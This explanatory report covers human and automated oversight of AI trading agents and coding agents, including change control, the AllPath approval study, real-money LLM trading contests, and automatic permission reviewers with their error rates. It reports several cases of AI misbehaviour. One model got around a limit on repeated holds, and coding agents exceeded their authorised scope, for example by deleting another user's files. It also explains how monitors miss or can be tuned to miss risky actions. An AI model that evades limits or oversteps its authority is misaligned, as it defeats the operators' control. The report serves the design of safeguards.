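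The firm also needs a log of who changed what, the old and new values, and who approved the change. The people whose changes it records must not be able to edit it. An automatic check can make the log more useful. When the reviewer approves a model, software calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. The trading system recalculates the fingerprint each morning and does not run the model if the fingerprint has changed. With such a check on celFS, Two Sigma could have found the first unauthorised change within a day.

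The check takes place before trading starts, so it adds no latency to orders, but it slows research and takes up reviewers' time. Suppose a firm has 40 researchers who each want to change a live model twice a week, and each change takes half an hour to review. The reviews would take 40 hours a week, enough to occupy one full-time reviewer at perhaps $400,000 a year. If a typical change would add $100,000 to annual profits, each trading day of delay costs $400. With 4,000 changes a year, a one-day wait for each would cost $1.6 million, bringing the total with the reviewer's pay to $2 million a year.

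Over the 53 months from March 2019 to August 2023, that would be about $9 million, compared with the $255 million that Two Sigma paid in repayments and penalties. But most firms will pay for reviews without ever avoiding such a loss. On these invented figures, and counting nothing else, the reviews save at least as much as they cost if they prevent a loss of that size at least once every 130 years or so.

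A firm can reduce the delay by applying its controls only to live models. Researchers can experiment freely on copies, since a bad idea there costs clients nothing. The firm can also let a researcher switch off a live model immediately but require two people to switch on an altered one. Stopping a model can leave the firm with positions to manage by other means, but it cannot secretly expand what the model can do.

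Models that update themselves are harder to control because there may be no proposed change for a person to review. A firm that retrains a model every night can approve the training procedure instead, though it still has to watch for small changes that add up over time, which ESMA warns about. If an AI agent can revise its own trading rules, the firm should apply the same restriction it applies to researchers and deny the agent direct access to the live version.

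This matters more as AI systems take over parts of the researcher's job. *When AI Trades, Who Is Responsible?* (2026), an opinion piece on the blog of CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes AlphaGPT, which the investment firm Man Group was using by mid-2025. AlphaGPT generates trading ideas, writes the code for them and tests them on past data. A system like that can produce proposals much faster than a person can review them, so a firm may be tempted to accept good test results in place of a review.

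### Whether authority passes to systems by inertia

According to the CFA Institute piece, decision authority moves from people to systems "not by design, but by inertia". Firms loosen limits to avoid interruptions and never tighten them again. They also use a system for new purposes because it seems to work, and start to assume its outputs are correct.

Two Sigma is the author's main example, but it doesn't fit well. The firm deliberately built its business around models that choose trades. The authority it failed to control was the power to change those models, and that power went to a person. The author also writes that the researcher changed models for nearly four years, but according to the SEC the changes spanned about 21 months. The firm failed to fix a weakness it knew about for more than four years, and that failure does look like inertia.

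Citigroup's threshold for suspending trading in a stock is a better example. Staff had a good reason to raise it in 2020, but they left it at the higher level for two years. This let the algorithm keep selling through larger price falls, although nobody had decided to allow that permanently.

Other transfers of authority have been deliberate. The NYSE planned its stock-by-stock introduction of autoquote, and market makers automate their quotes because slower ones lose money. Inertia explains the gradual loosening of controls better than it explains the original decision to automate. The remedies differ because a firm can review a deliberate decision when making it, but has to search for changes that nobody thought of as decisions.

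To help with that, the author suggests that an investment committee regularly examine how often a system operates close to its limits, when people override it, and how its behaviour changes with the market. Suppose a system used more than 90 percent of its position limit on 2 days in January and 15 days in June. Even if it never exceeded the limit, the committee would have reason to ask why it is now taking larger positions, before someone raises the limit to allow them.

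### How much firms have handed over

ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) summarises the best European figures, which come from a survey in the third quarter of 2025. About 730 firms reported 836 uses of AI. Most were for internal work such as drafting, summarising, processing data and writing code. Firms classed 5 percent, or about 42, as highly autonomous, with the human "out of the loop".

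| Use of AI | Number reported | Share of 836 |
|---|---|---|
| Managing portfolio risk | 20 | 2.4% |
| Choosing the mix of a portfolio | 19 | 2.3% |
| Algorithmic trading | 10 | 1.2% |
| High-frequency trading | 3 | 0.4% |
| Automated investment advice | 2 | 0.2% |

About 17 percent of the 836 uses involved AI agents, and firms classed only a tenth of those, about 14 uses, as highly autonomous. Most of the highly autonomous systems were therefore not agents in this sense. Firms had 429 of the uses in production and 391 in development or testing, and did not give the status of the other 16.

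The sample is a poor guide to European trading as a whole. Portugal and Malta accounted for 319 of the respondents, about 44 percent, while Germany accounted for 10, the Netherlands 8 and Luxembourg 5. At least 63 percent of the firms had fewer than 50 employees. Among large firms, 96 percent were using AI or planning to, compared with a minority of the smallest firms. A survey with more large trading firms would probably have found more AI in trading.

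The number of uses is also a poor measure of how many decisions they make. A tool that summarises one report a week counts as one use, and so does a system that sends a million orders a day. Because the survey covered AI, it would also leave out trading algorithms that follow simple written rules, including a router like Knight's, which made nearly all its decisions without a person. The survey supports the conclusion that few of these firms had given AI a part in trading by late 2025, but it can't show how much of the market's trading runs without human approval.

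Some of the boldest claims about autonomy come from currency trading. Euromoney's *Foreign exchange* reports that the Dutch bank ING has "fully autonomous trading algos". It also cites Kevin Rodgers, a former head of currency trading at Deutsche Bank, who predicted in 2019 that completely automated firms would run the market within 20 years. Outsiders can learn little about a bank's oversight from the label "fully autonomous" unless the bank also explains who sets an algorithm's limits, approves its updates and controls the kill switch.

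*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that traders expect to keep their jobs for a while, because AI agents might go rogue and because human relationships are valuable. Traders have an obvious interest in saying so, but relationships do matter for large trades, where a client may need to trust the dealer not to reveal the client's plans.

### One risk manager for eight agents

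Some of their bosses expect a larger change. In *AI could shrink trader roles*, an article by the trade publication Risk.net, senior staff at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management business saw bond markets, hedging and managing risk positions as suitable for automation. One interviewee wondered whether to replace ten traders with "eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager".

If each of the eight agents sent 10,000 orders a day, the risk manager would have less than 0.4 seconds for each order over an eight-and-a-half-hour day. The manager could instead spend five minutes on each of about 100 unusual cases, or one order in 800. The effectiveness of this review would then depend on how the system picks those cases. The AI engineer is the person most likely to build both the software that picks them and the agents it is supposed to monitor.

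Such a small team would also struggle with change control. If it has only one engineer, nobody else may be able to review a change to the agents' code or settings. The risk manager could approve the change without understanding it, which would satisfy a rule requiring two signatures but add little protection. Holidays are another problem, as they were for Citigroup's alert desk.

A firm could solve both problems by sharing reviewers among several desks. The firm would save less on salaries than one would expect from the figure of two people for eight agents, but a reviewer from another desk would have less reason to approve a change just because it might raise the team's profits.

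### A named person for each algorithm

A firm can usually trace a bad trade to the trader who chose it, but when a model chooses the trades, responsibility can be spread among the researchers who designed it, the engineers who installed it and the managers who use it. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, warned in its December 2024 guidance on AI that responsibility becomes hard to allocate when systems act autonomously in ways that are difficult to explain and several parts of a firm share the work.

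One remedy is to name two owners for every algorithm. The code owner answers for how it works and for every change to it. The business owner answers for how it is used, including which clients' money it may trade and how much it may lose. If a model turns out to copy older forecasts, the code owner has to explain how the change got through, and if the desk kept trading the model after its risks had doubled, the business owner has to explain why.

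UK law adds personal duties. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, the most senior staff need a regulator's approval for their posts, and a document sets out what each of them is responsible for. The FCA's rules also cover less senior staff who approve a trading algorithm or a material change to it, or who manage the monitoring of its compliance. The firm must check that these people are fit for the job.

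| Person | Main decisions | Time to make them |
|---|---|---|
| Code owner | Design, testing and changes | Hours to weeks before release |
| Business owner | Purpose, limits and when to stop | Days to weeks, or minutes in an emergency |
| Senior manager | Staff, access rights and response to warnings | Weeks to months |

A senior manager is liable for a failure only if the regulator shows that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and that the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

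A case from outside trading shows how this works for technology. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers then could not use them. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to make sure the bank properly managed the supplier building the system. Those steps included getting enough assurance that the supplier was ready, but nobody expected him to have inspected every failed payment.

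People can fairly be held responsible for automated trading in the same way, because the most important decisions at Knight and Two Sigma could be made slowly. Knight's managers could not have seen each mistaken trade, but they had years to connect the account limit to the router. Two Sigma did not need to react quickly to restrict access to celFS.

Under this approach, however, a manager who fears punishment may collect signatures and reports to prove they took reasonable steps without making the system safer, much as Knight's chief executive certified controls that did not work. And if two dealers' programs learn to keep spreads wide, there may be no manager to punish, because none acted unreasonably. The firm should still have to repay its customers in such cases, because otherwise they would bear the cost of a system that the firm profits from.

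An owner also needs the authority to block a release, access to the log and enough time to read it, because otherwise naming an owner mainly decides in advance who will be blamed.

### What an agent can reach

AI agents make access rights more important, because an agent can use whatever databases and tools the firm connects it to. The Dubai Financial Services Authority's *Frontier and agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes what an agent is capable of, what it has access to and what authority the firm intends it to have. Two Sigma's researchers had access beyond their intended authority, since they were supposed to get approval for changes but could write to the database without it. An agent with the same access could make thousands of changes in the time a researcher needs for one.

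FINMA raised the issue again on 2 December 2026. EconoTimes' *FINMA Urges Stronger Controls for Autonomous AI in Swiss Finance* (2026) reports that the regulator wants firms to strengthen their governance of autonomous AI, control which systems it can reach and monitor what it does. FINMA is also examining when a person should review an agent's actions. Inside IT's *Finma warnt den Finanzplatz vor KI-Risiken* (2026) covers the regulator's annual risk review. In it, Marianne Bourgoz, who leads FINMA's work on integrated risk, warns that agents may gain access to sensitive data, applications and business processes, which would give attackers new ways in.

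These requests are broad, and FINMA's concerns extend well beyond trading to money laundering and cyberattacks, but a firm can turn the requests into specific rules. For example, a trading agent might be allowed to read market data, propose changes to a model and send orders within a limit, but not to edit the live model, the limit or the log. An attacker who took control of that agent could still make bad trades, but could not raise the limit or erase the record.

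Deciding when a person should review an agent's actions is harder. In October 2026, a global financial watchdog called for clear, risk-based triggers that would require an agent to seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The simplest triggers use facts that software can check, such as an order above $1 million or a first trade in a new market, but they miss actions that look routine and serve a harmful purpose.

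Barclays has built an experimental system to catch some of those. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026) reports that it "reads the mind" of agents based on language models and flags when they are about to do something risky. Monitoring of this kind generally looks for warning signs in a model's reasoning or internal activity before the model acts.

If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a detector flags 2 percent of the harmless ones, a person would have about 20 false alarms to review instead of 1,000 actions. That is manageable if the flagged actions can wait. The detector would also miss some risky actions, so it could supplement fixed limits but not replace them.

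The detector would need its own change control. Someone has to choose how suspicious an action must look before the detector flags it, and a small change to that setting could stop most of the alarms. The team whose agents the detector interrupts would have a reason to make that change, so another team should have to approve it.

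## AllPath, 2026: one AI trading agent run with and without human approval

AllPath is a personal trading agent that reviews its own trading every night and proposes changes to its own rules. In *AllPath*, Zhang (2026) describes running it for two and a half weeks with a person approving each change, then for five weeks with the changes taking effect automatically. The agent used Anthropic's Claude models and traded US shares and options at live prices, but with simulated money. Because the agent was the same in both periods, the record shows how long approval took and what the person later undid without it.

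### How the agent trades and changes its rules

Each strategy is a text file that a person can read. It contains the reason for holding a share, the trading rules, an authorisation level and a status. The software keeps every earlier version. The example strategy that comes with the program buys $8,000 of Nvidia shares if the account holds none and the price is below $205, and sells them all if the price falls below $170.

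An ordinary program called the rule engine, not the language model, compares the active strategies with the market every 15 to 60 minutes during trading hours. When a rule's condition is met, the engine notifies the operator, prepares an order for approval or sends the order at once, depending on the authorisation level. Every order must first pass limits on its value and on the number of trades per day.

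After the market closes, the agent reviews the day. Software gives it a summary of trades and price movements, along with the full text of the strategies, and the agent can look up more information in up to 12 rounds. It then writes a report and may propose changes to a strategy. It can't place orders during the review or edit the strategy files directly.

A proposed change must pass three code checks. The strategy file must be exactly as it was when the agent wrote the proposal, so that the change can't overwrite a newer edit. The version number must go up. And the proposal may alter only the strategy's reasoning and rules, which stops the agent from widening its own authority. It can propose raising the $170 stop to $180, but it can't switch a strategy from asking first to acting alone, or change the status so that the engine stops watching. It can still propose larger positions, because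 the rules include conditions on position size. Two Sigma's researchers faced no such barrier when they edited the settings of live models.

The operator could also ask the agent in a chat for orders and rule changes. Changes proposed there needed the operator's approval in both periods.

### Six proposals and two refusals

Between 11 and 27 August 2026 the nightly reviews produced six proposals. The operator approved four and rejected two.

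The first proposal corrected a serious mistake. The Nvidia strategy was supposed to stop buying once the position reached a certain share of the account. The file gave the target share as a decimal, 0.2 for 20 percent, but the rules allowed purchases while the share was below 12, intended as 12 percent. The engine treated 12 as 1,200 percent, so the limit never applied. The agent noticed the mismatch and proposed limits of 0.16 and 0.2. It also proposed deleting a rule that bought after price rises, because a purchase that day had raised the average cost of the shares by 2.4 percent. The operator approved both changes.

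The two rejected proposals concerned Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Both strategies were set to buy as prices fell, but prices had risen. For example, a strategy might be set to buy at $205, $195 and $185 when the share climbs to $220. The agent proposed adding a purchase close to the current price and, in Nvidia's case, raising the position limits as well. It argued that this was not chasing a rally, because the price was returning to a level where buyers had appeared before. The operator believed that chip shares move in cycles and that it was better to wait for the next fall.

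Both proposals passed the code checks because they were valid changes to valid files. Zhang treats the refusals as the human's distinct contribution. They show a person applying a belief that the agent lacked, but not that the belief was right, because the paper does not report whether the purchases would have made money. The operator also recorded the reason from memory on 12 September, two to three weeks after the decisions. Applying this belief didn't require an approval screen, since the operator could have written it into both strategies, where the agent would have read it before making a proposal.

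### What the waiting cost

The operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on a proposal. The shortest wait was 11 minutes and the longest, over a weekend, was 80.7 hours. Because the agent made its proposals after the market had closed, a wait of median length could fall entirely outside trading hours. If a review ended at 8 p.m. in New York, a decision 8.8 hours later would come at 4:48 a.m., well before trading began at 9:30. The longest wait must have included some trading hours, since the market closes for only 65.5 hours over an ordinary weekend.

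Approving individual orders cost more. The agent noted that the operator took roughly 20 to 120 minutes to approve them, and prices moved in the meantime. One rule was to sell shares in the chip company Micron above $1,050, but the sale went through at $1,038, at least 1.1 percent lower. Another was to buy below $1,030, but the purchase went through at $1,034. On a $10,000 sale, 1.1 percent is about $110. The agent picked these two cases because they went badly, so they probably overstate the average cost. Prices can also move in the operator's favour during the wait.

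A person may decide on an order after the price has moved. The approval screen reduces this danger by showing the price that triggered the order beside the current one. In a demonstration, a rule to buy shares in the chip company AMD triggers at $154.62, and the price is $164.15 by the time the operator looks. Seeing both prices, the operator can reject the purchase if it no longer makes sense.

### Five weeks without approval

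On the evening of 27 August the operator changed one setting. From then on, changes from the nightly review took effect as soon as they passed the code checks.

| Changes from the nightly review | With approval | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 11 to 27 August | 27 August to 2 October |
| Proposed | 6 | 56 |
| Rejected by code checks | 0 | 0 |
| Rejected by the operator | 2 | Operator not asked |
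| Took effect | 4 | 56 |
| Time to a decision | Median 8.8 hours | Within about 2 minutes |

The faster pace of proposals is weak evidence that the agent became bolder. The second period was twice as long, the market had changed, and 24 of the 56 changes came from a second account that had no nightly review of its own until 14 September.

Dropping approval probably saved more of the operator's time than trading time, because most proposals would have reached the operator while the market was closed. It may not have saved much of either. At five minutes per proposal, reviewing all 56 would have taken less than five hours over the five weeks.

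The code checks test whether a change is in the right form and within the agent's authority. They rejected nothing in either period, apparently because every change the agent proposed met both conditions. On 8 September, another safeguard cancelled three outdated drafts from the chat so that an old approval link could not apply them.

The 56 changes affected 20 strategies. Every change rewrote a strategy's reasoning, and most also edited its existing rules. The agent moved four of the prices at which the engine would sell closer to the market and five further away, so there is no sign that it was steadily loosening its limits. It also added 19 rules.

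The operator later removed 11 of those 19 rules through the chat, after a median of eight days and a maximum of 17. Four of the removals were a single decision. On 31 August the agent had added the same rule to four strategies, for salvaging an option's remaining value, and on 8 September the operator deleted it from all four.

### Oversight after the fact

Zhang interprets the removals as "oversight moving in time rather than disappearing", which is partly right. During the second period, the operator could no longer prevent a change made by the nightly review but could still correct it afterwards. Whether correction is an adequate substitute for prevention depends on what the rule does before the operator corrects it.

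Deleting a rule restores the strategy, but it doesn't reverse the rule's trades. If a new rule buys $8,000 of shares and they fall by 10 percent before the operator deletes the rule, the account has lost $800. A rule can also act quickly, because the engine checks it about 40 to 160 times in six trading days.

For some of AllPath's changes, a late correction was as good as an early one. The second account copied the operator's real holdings but never sent orders, so its 24 changes could not cause a trade unless the operator placed it by hand. In the main account, the outcome depended on the authorisation level. If a strategy's orders required approval, the operator would still see each purchase before it happened. Otherwise, the engine could send orders alone, and the new setting removed the last human decision before a trade, which had been the approval of rule changes.

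Zhang does not report how many of the removed rules had already triggered a trade, which would show how much oversight the operator lost. A removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad, since the operator might have been reorganising the strategy. The operator never restored the old version of a condition that the agent had edited. The edits may have been good, or nobody may have noticed them, since a changed number in an old rule is harder to spot than a new rule.

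A single payment can lose everything an agent holds. In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, about $250,000, according to Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). This happened even though its developer had told it to "make no mistakes". A review eight days later would not have recovered the money, but a fixed cap on each transfer would have blocked the payment without human approval.

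### The strategies that nobody was watching

Zhang catalogues 20 faults and design problems from AllPath's construction and use. An independent reviewer assigned to attack each new version of the software caught 13 of them before release. In one of these, approving an out-of-date proposal would have silently undone a tighter stop that the operator had already accepted. Six other faults appeared only in live operation.

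In the most instructive of these faults, all four strategies then in use were marked "draft" for several days. The rule engine watches only active strategies, so it was not checking their stops. Every screen showed the strategies as normal, and the operator found the fault by hand. If Nvidia had dropped from $200 to $150 during those days, a stop at $170 would not have triggered a sale. Neither human approval nor a limit on orders could have caught the fault, because both act only on orders that have been created, and the fault kept the sell orders from being created.

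AllPath now puts a permanent "not monitored" label on such strategies and shows when the engine last ran. The label is an improvement, but someone still has to look at it. A program could instead compare the account's shares with the list of active strategies every morning and alert the operator to any holding without a working stop.

Other faults also misled the operator about the account. AllPath once displayed the time it had sent an order, 16:27 on a Monday, as the time of the trade. The market was closed then, and the trade took place at 9:34 the next morning, which misled the operator for 17 hours. During the period without approval, the broker's system answered several option orders with a success message that contained no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although the trades never existed, and switched off the five rules behind them because each rule can act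 only once. The operator discovered this by reading the journal, and the software now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

In another case, a program that AllPath needed for trading options went missing. The engine had already sold the related shares, but it failed for two and a half hours to close the option positions, logging 18 errors before it succeeded. The engine was right to try to close the positions, and requiring a person to approve the sale would not have restored the missing program.

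### A circuit breaker for autonomy

When the operator gave up approval, AllPath kept a circuit breaker that could bring it back. The software tracks the account's highest value and calculates how far the account has fallen since:

*fall from peak = (highest value − current value) ÷ highest value*

The operator chooses the threshold. If it were 10 percent and the account had peaked at $100,000, the breaker would trip at $90,000. After that, every change from the nightly review would need the operator's approval. Trading would continue under the existing rules, and only a person could restore the agent's ability to change them without approval.

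This is a milder response than stopping the system, and unlike a kill switch, it leaves the stops that protect the account working. But the breaker never tripped during the five weeks, so nobody knows how well it would work. Because it measures the whole account, a bad rule that lost $3,000 out of $100,000 would not trip it, while a general fall in share prices might, even if the agent had done nothing wrong. It also leaves earlier changes in force, and it would not have tripped because of the four unwatched strategies until they had lost a good deal of money.

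### One operator and simulated money

The operator who approved, rejected and removed the changes is also the paper's first author, and helped decide which incidents to include and how to interpret them. The counts and times come from the system's own log. Outsiders can compare most of them with a public daily journal, but the full log is private.

The two periods came one after the other, under different market conditions. The August rally prompted both rejected proposals, and the operator might have rejected more or fewer in September. Six decisions are also too few to estimate how often a person would refuse. The chat, where the operator approved 53 of 57 proposals, is not a good comparison group for the second period because people are likely to approve changes they have asked for.

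There is even less evidence about orders, since only 12 stock orders went through approval and the operator accepted 11. Zhang does not report the account's return, reasonably arguing that seven and a half weeks would be too short to judge it. The paper therefore can't show which arrangement made more money or was safer. However, a person did find problems, and object to trades, that the code checks were not designed to catch.

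The operator may also have behaved differently because the money was simulated. With real savings at stake, a person might read each proposal more carefully, or panic and override good rules.

### Trials with real money

In several trials in 2025 and 2026, language models traded with real money, but no trial compared the same agent with and without human approval. In October 2025 the company Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency futures in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nobody intervened in the trading, according to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*. The models made a decision every two or three minutes and chose how much to borrow. One model with about $10,300 in its account bought $67,000 of bitcoin.

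Four of the six models lost money. The final balances in ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* range from $4,126 to $12,231 and add up to about $42,300, a loss of 30 percent. In a later round with US technology shares, eight models entered four contests each and lost about a third of the money, with a profit in only 6 of the 32 results, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, said that giving a language model money and leaving it alone is "not a thing yet".

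Nof1 also saw a model get around a limit in a test before the first contest. The model could choose "hold" no more than three times in a row. After the third hold, it issued a new trading plan, which the rule permitted, and then went back to holding. A cap on position size is harder to evade this way, because software can measure the position directly.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set stricter limits. They gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events such as elections and the weather. No model could put more than 15 percent of its account into one market, borrow money or use unapproved tools. People monitored the system but could not override individual trades. After 57 days, every model had lost between 16 and 31 percent.

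The 15 percent limit worked as intended, but it slows losses without capping their total. A model that bet the maximum and lost it all ten times in a row would have 0.85¹⁰ of its money left, or about $1,970 out of $10,000. A breaker like AllPath's responds to accumulated losses, and one set at 15 percent would have tripped in all six accounts, since each fell at least 16.3 percent from its peak. Approving each trade would also have been feasible, since reviewing all 2,916 at 30 seconds each would take about 24 hours, but the reviewer would have helped only if they predicted events better than the models did.

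The largest trial was DX Terminal Pro, in which 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* that users could set limits, pause an agent or sell everything, but could not choose ordinary trades. Software outside the model enforced the maximum trade size and rejected invalid orders. Those limits did not stop the agents from acting alike, and on one day 1,544 of them bought the same token within an hour.

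| Trial | Limits outside the model | People's role during trading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | Six cryptocurrencies, four types of action | None | Total fell 30% |
| Prediction Arena, on Kalshi | 15% of the account per market, no borrowing | Monitoring, no override of trades | All six lost 16% to 31% |
| DX Terminal Pro | Trade size, price tolerance, approved tokens | Users set limits and could pause or sell everything | Median account kept 49% of its value |

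The follow-up, *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 16.2 percent of the DX Terminal Pro accounts made a profit. Fees explain part of this. Each trade cost 2.3 percent, so an agent that traded its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it to fees.

The follow-up also covers a second group of agents, which traded mostly with simulated money and could borrow. Some of them stated how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close their position. These agents took positions just as large as the others did, and had them forcibly closed more often. An automatic order to sell after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percent per position, but the agents still would not have made a profit overall.

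Automatic protection failed here much as it did at AllPath. In one 48-hour period, a software error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. One agent also made 31 of its 32 trades under a strategy that had already been deleted, and it was still citing that strategy's text three weeks later.

In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood (2026) began letting retail customers connect AI agents that can trade without approval of each order. The Information reported that by early July customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for these agents, mostly to experiment. Robinhood notifies the customer after every trade and lets the customer disconnect the agent at any time, but it does not supervise the agents, and customers bear the losses. Like AllPath's operator during the second period, a customer can correct the agent after a trade but is notified too late to prevent it. The firmest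 limit is that the agent can use only the money the customer has put in a separate account, which Robinhood requires.

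## AI coding agents: whether the methods used in trading carry over

A Robinhood customer can cap a trading agent's losses by putting only a little money in its account. A spending cap does much less to contain a coding agent, an AI agent that writes and changes software, because the agent can do serious harm without spending anything. To repair a website, a coding agent might read the site's files, edit some of them, run tests, download a missing component and publish the result. One task can take hundreds of such actions, and a single mistake can delete customer records or make a password public.

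In a 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, 31 percent of developers said they used AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, the figure was 59 percent, according to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

### From approving every command to reviewing exceptions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve every command and file change. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but notes that users couldn't start a large task and walk away. Many users therefore loosened the controls themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half the users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance, and a quarter of sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

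Developers of coding agents have replaced most of these requests with isolation, fixed rules and automatic review. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company does this for Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can reach the internet. It can contact approved internet addresses but not forbidden ones, and it needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Rules let common harmless commands run without approval, and block specific dangerous ones or hold them for approval. Employees can't override the company's basic requirements, much as a trader can't lift a hard block.

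When OpenAI's Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second AI model can decide whether to allow it, in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it changes who decides but not the sandbox's limits. The paper illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of three.

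Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, allows edits inside the project folder without review. Programmers normally keep earlier versions of those files, so they can undo a bad edit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a model checks riskier actions in two stages. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reasons about the flagged actions. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that it judges the agent's actions rather than its justifications. If the model refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. AllPath's circuit breaker is similar but responds to losses instead of refusals.

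### How closely people supervise coding agents

Users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's requests according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97 percent according to its August figures. These percentages don't directly measure carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 percent of requests if 97 percent were harmless. By contrast, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Approving a plan is like approving a parent order, since one decision covers many small actions and concerns something the user understands. However, a rejection may just mean that the user wanted a better plan.

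Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while the automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, which fits the research on alert fatigue.

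The reviewer blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that the reviewer allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, so human approval would have added almost nothing. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a developer protecting a company's live database might well look more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

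Supervision also changes with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of its stretches of work compared with 5 percent for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them. Many of the interruptions had little to do with safety, though. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information, and sometimes because it was slow or stuck.

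Developers who check an agent's code carefully do not always check its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 users of coding agents, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentage may not apply to developers in general. The gap matters because an agent can delete a file or expose a password even when the code it writes is good.

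A request for approval may also be unhelpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the user had approved a request that showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, the warning Citigroup's trader received about the basket's value gave no total.

### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

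An automatic reviewer can approve an action it should stop or block one it should allow. Published error rates vary widely because the tests used very different actions.

| Actions tested | Bad actions passed | Sound actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions at Anthropic | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial data leaks, Anthropic | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not tested |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not tested |
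| Artificial cases of overreach, OpenAI | 9.7% | Not tested |
| Independent test of three products | 54% to 93% | 10% to 37% |

The 17 percent figure comes from real sessions in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. It is the most realistic of the developers' figures but also the least precise, because it is based on only 52 cases. The true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

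The 0.4 percent figure measures how often the reviewer wrongly refuses an action. A wrong refusal usually matters little, because the agent tries another approach, but refusals add up over a long session. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto, a customer, included a refusal, and cites this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. Yet at an error rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 actions would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one mistaken refusal. Nobody can tell how much harm Gusto's refusals prevented without knowing how many were correct.

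OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues use this rate to measure convenience, comparing the reviewer's decisions with requests that users had approved. Since users approve nearly everything, the reviewer's agreement with them is weak evidence of good judgement.

The independent test produced far worse results. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Across the three products, the reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went beyond the task's permitted scope. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted, without saying whose. The agent tried to delete another person's files, and the reviewer approved.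 Using stronger models as reviewers did not reliably help.

The main reason was missing information. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. When the researchers added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the reviewers passed only 8 to 26 percent of those 132 actions and also blocked fewer sound ones. The agents improved even more, with none trying to exceed the scope in 384 new runs that stated it. Stating the scope before the work began therefore prevented more errors than a better reviewer did, much as a pension fund's minimum price makes it unnecessary to inspect each sale.

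### Where coding differs from trading

When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half the answers were about making agents bounded, observable or reversible. Trading firms can provide much of this because their systems do one kind of thing. Every order has a price and a size, and a firm can add up its positions and losses in one currency. Knight's $2 million limit would have caught the router's fault even though nobody at the firm had foreseen it.

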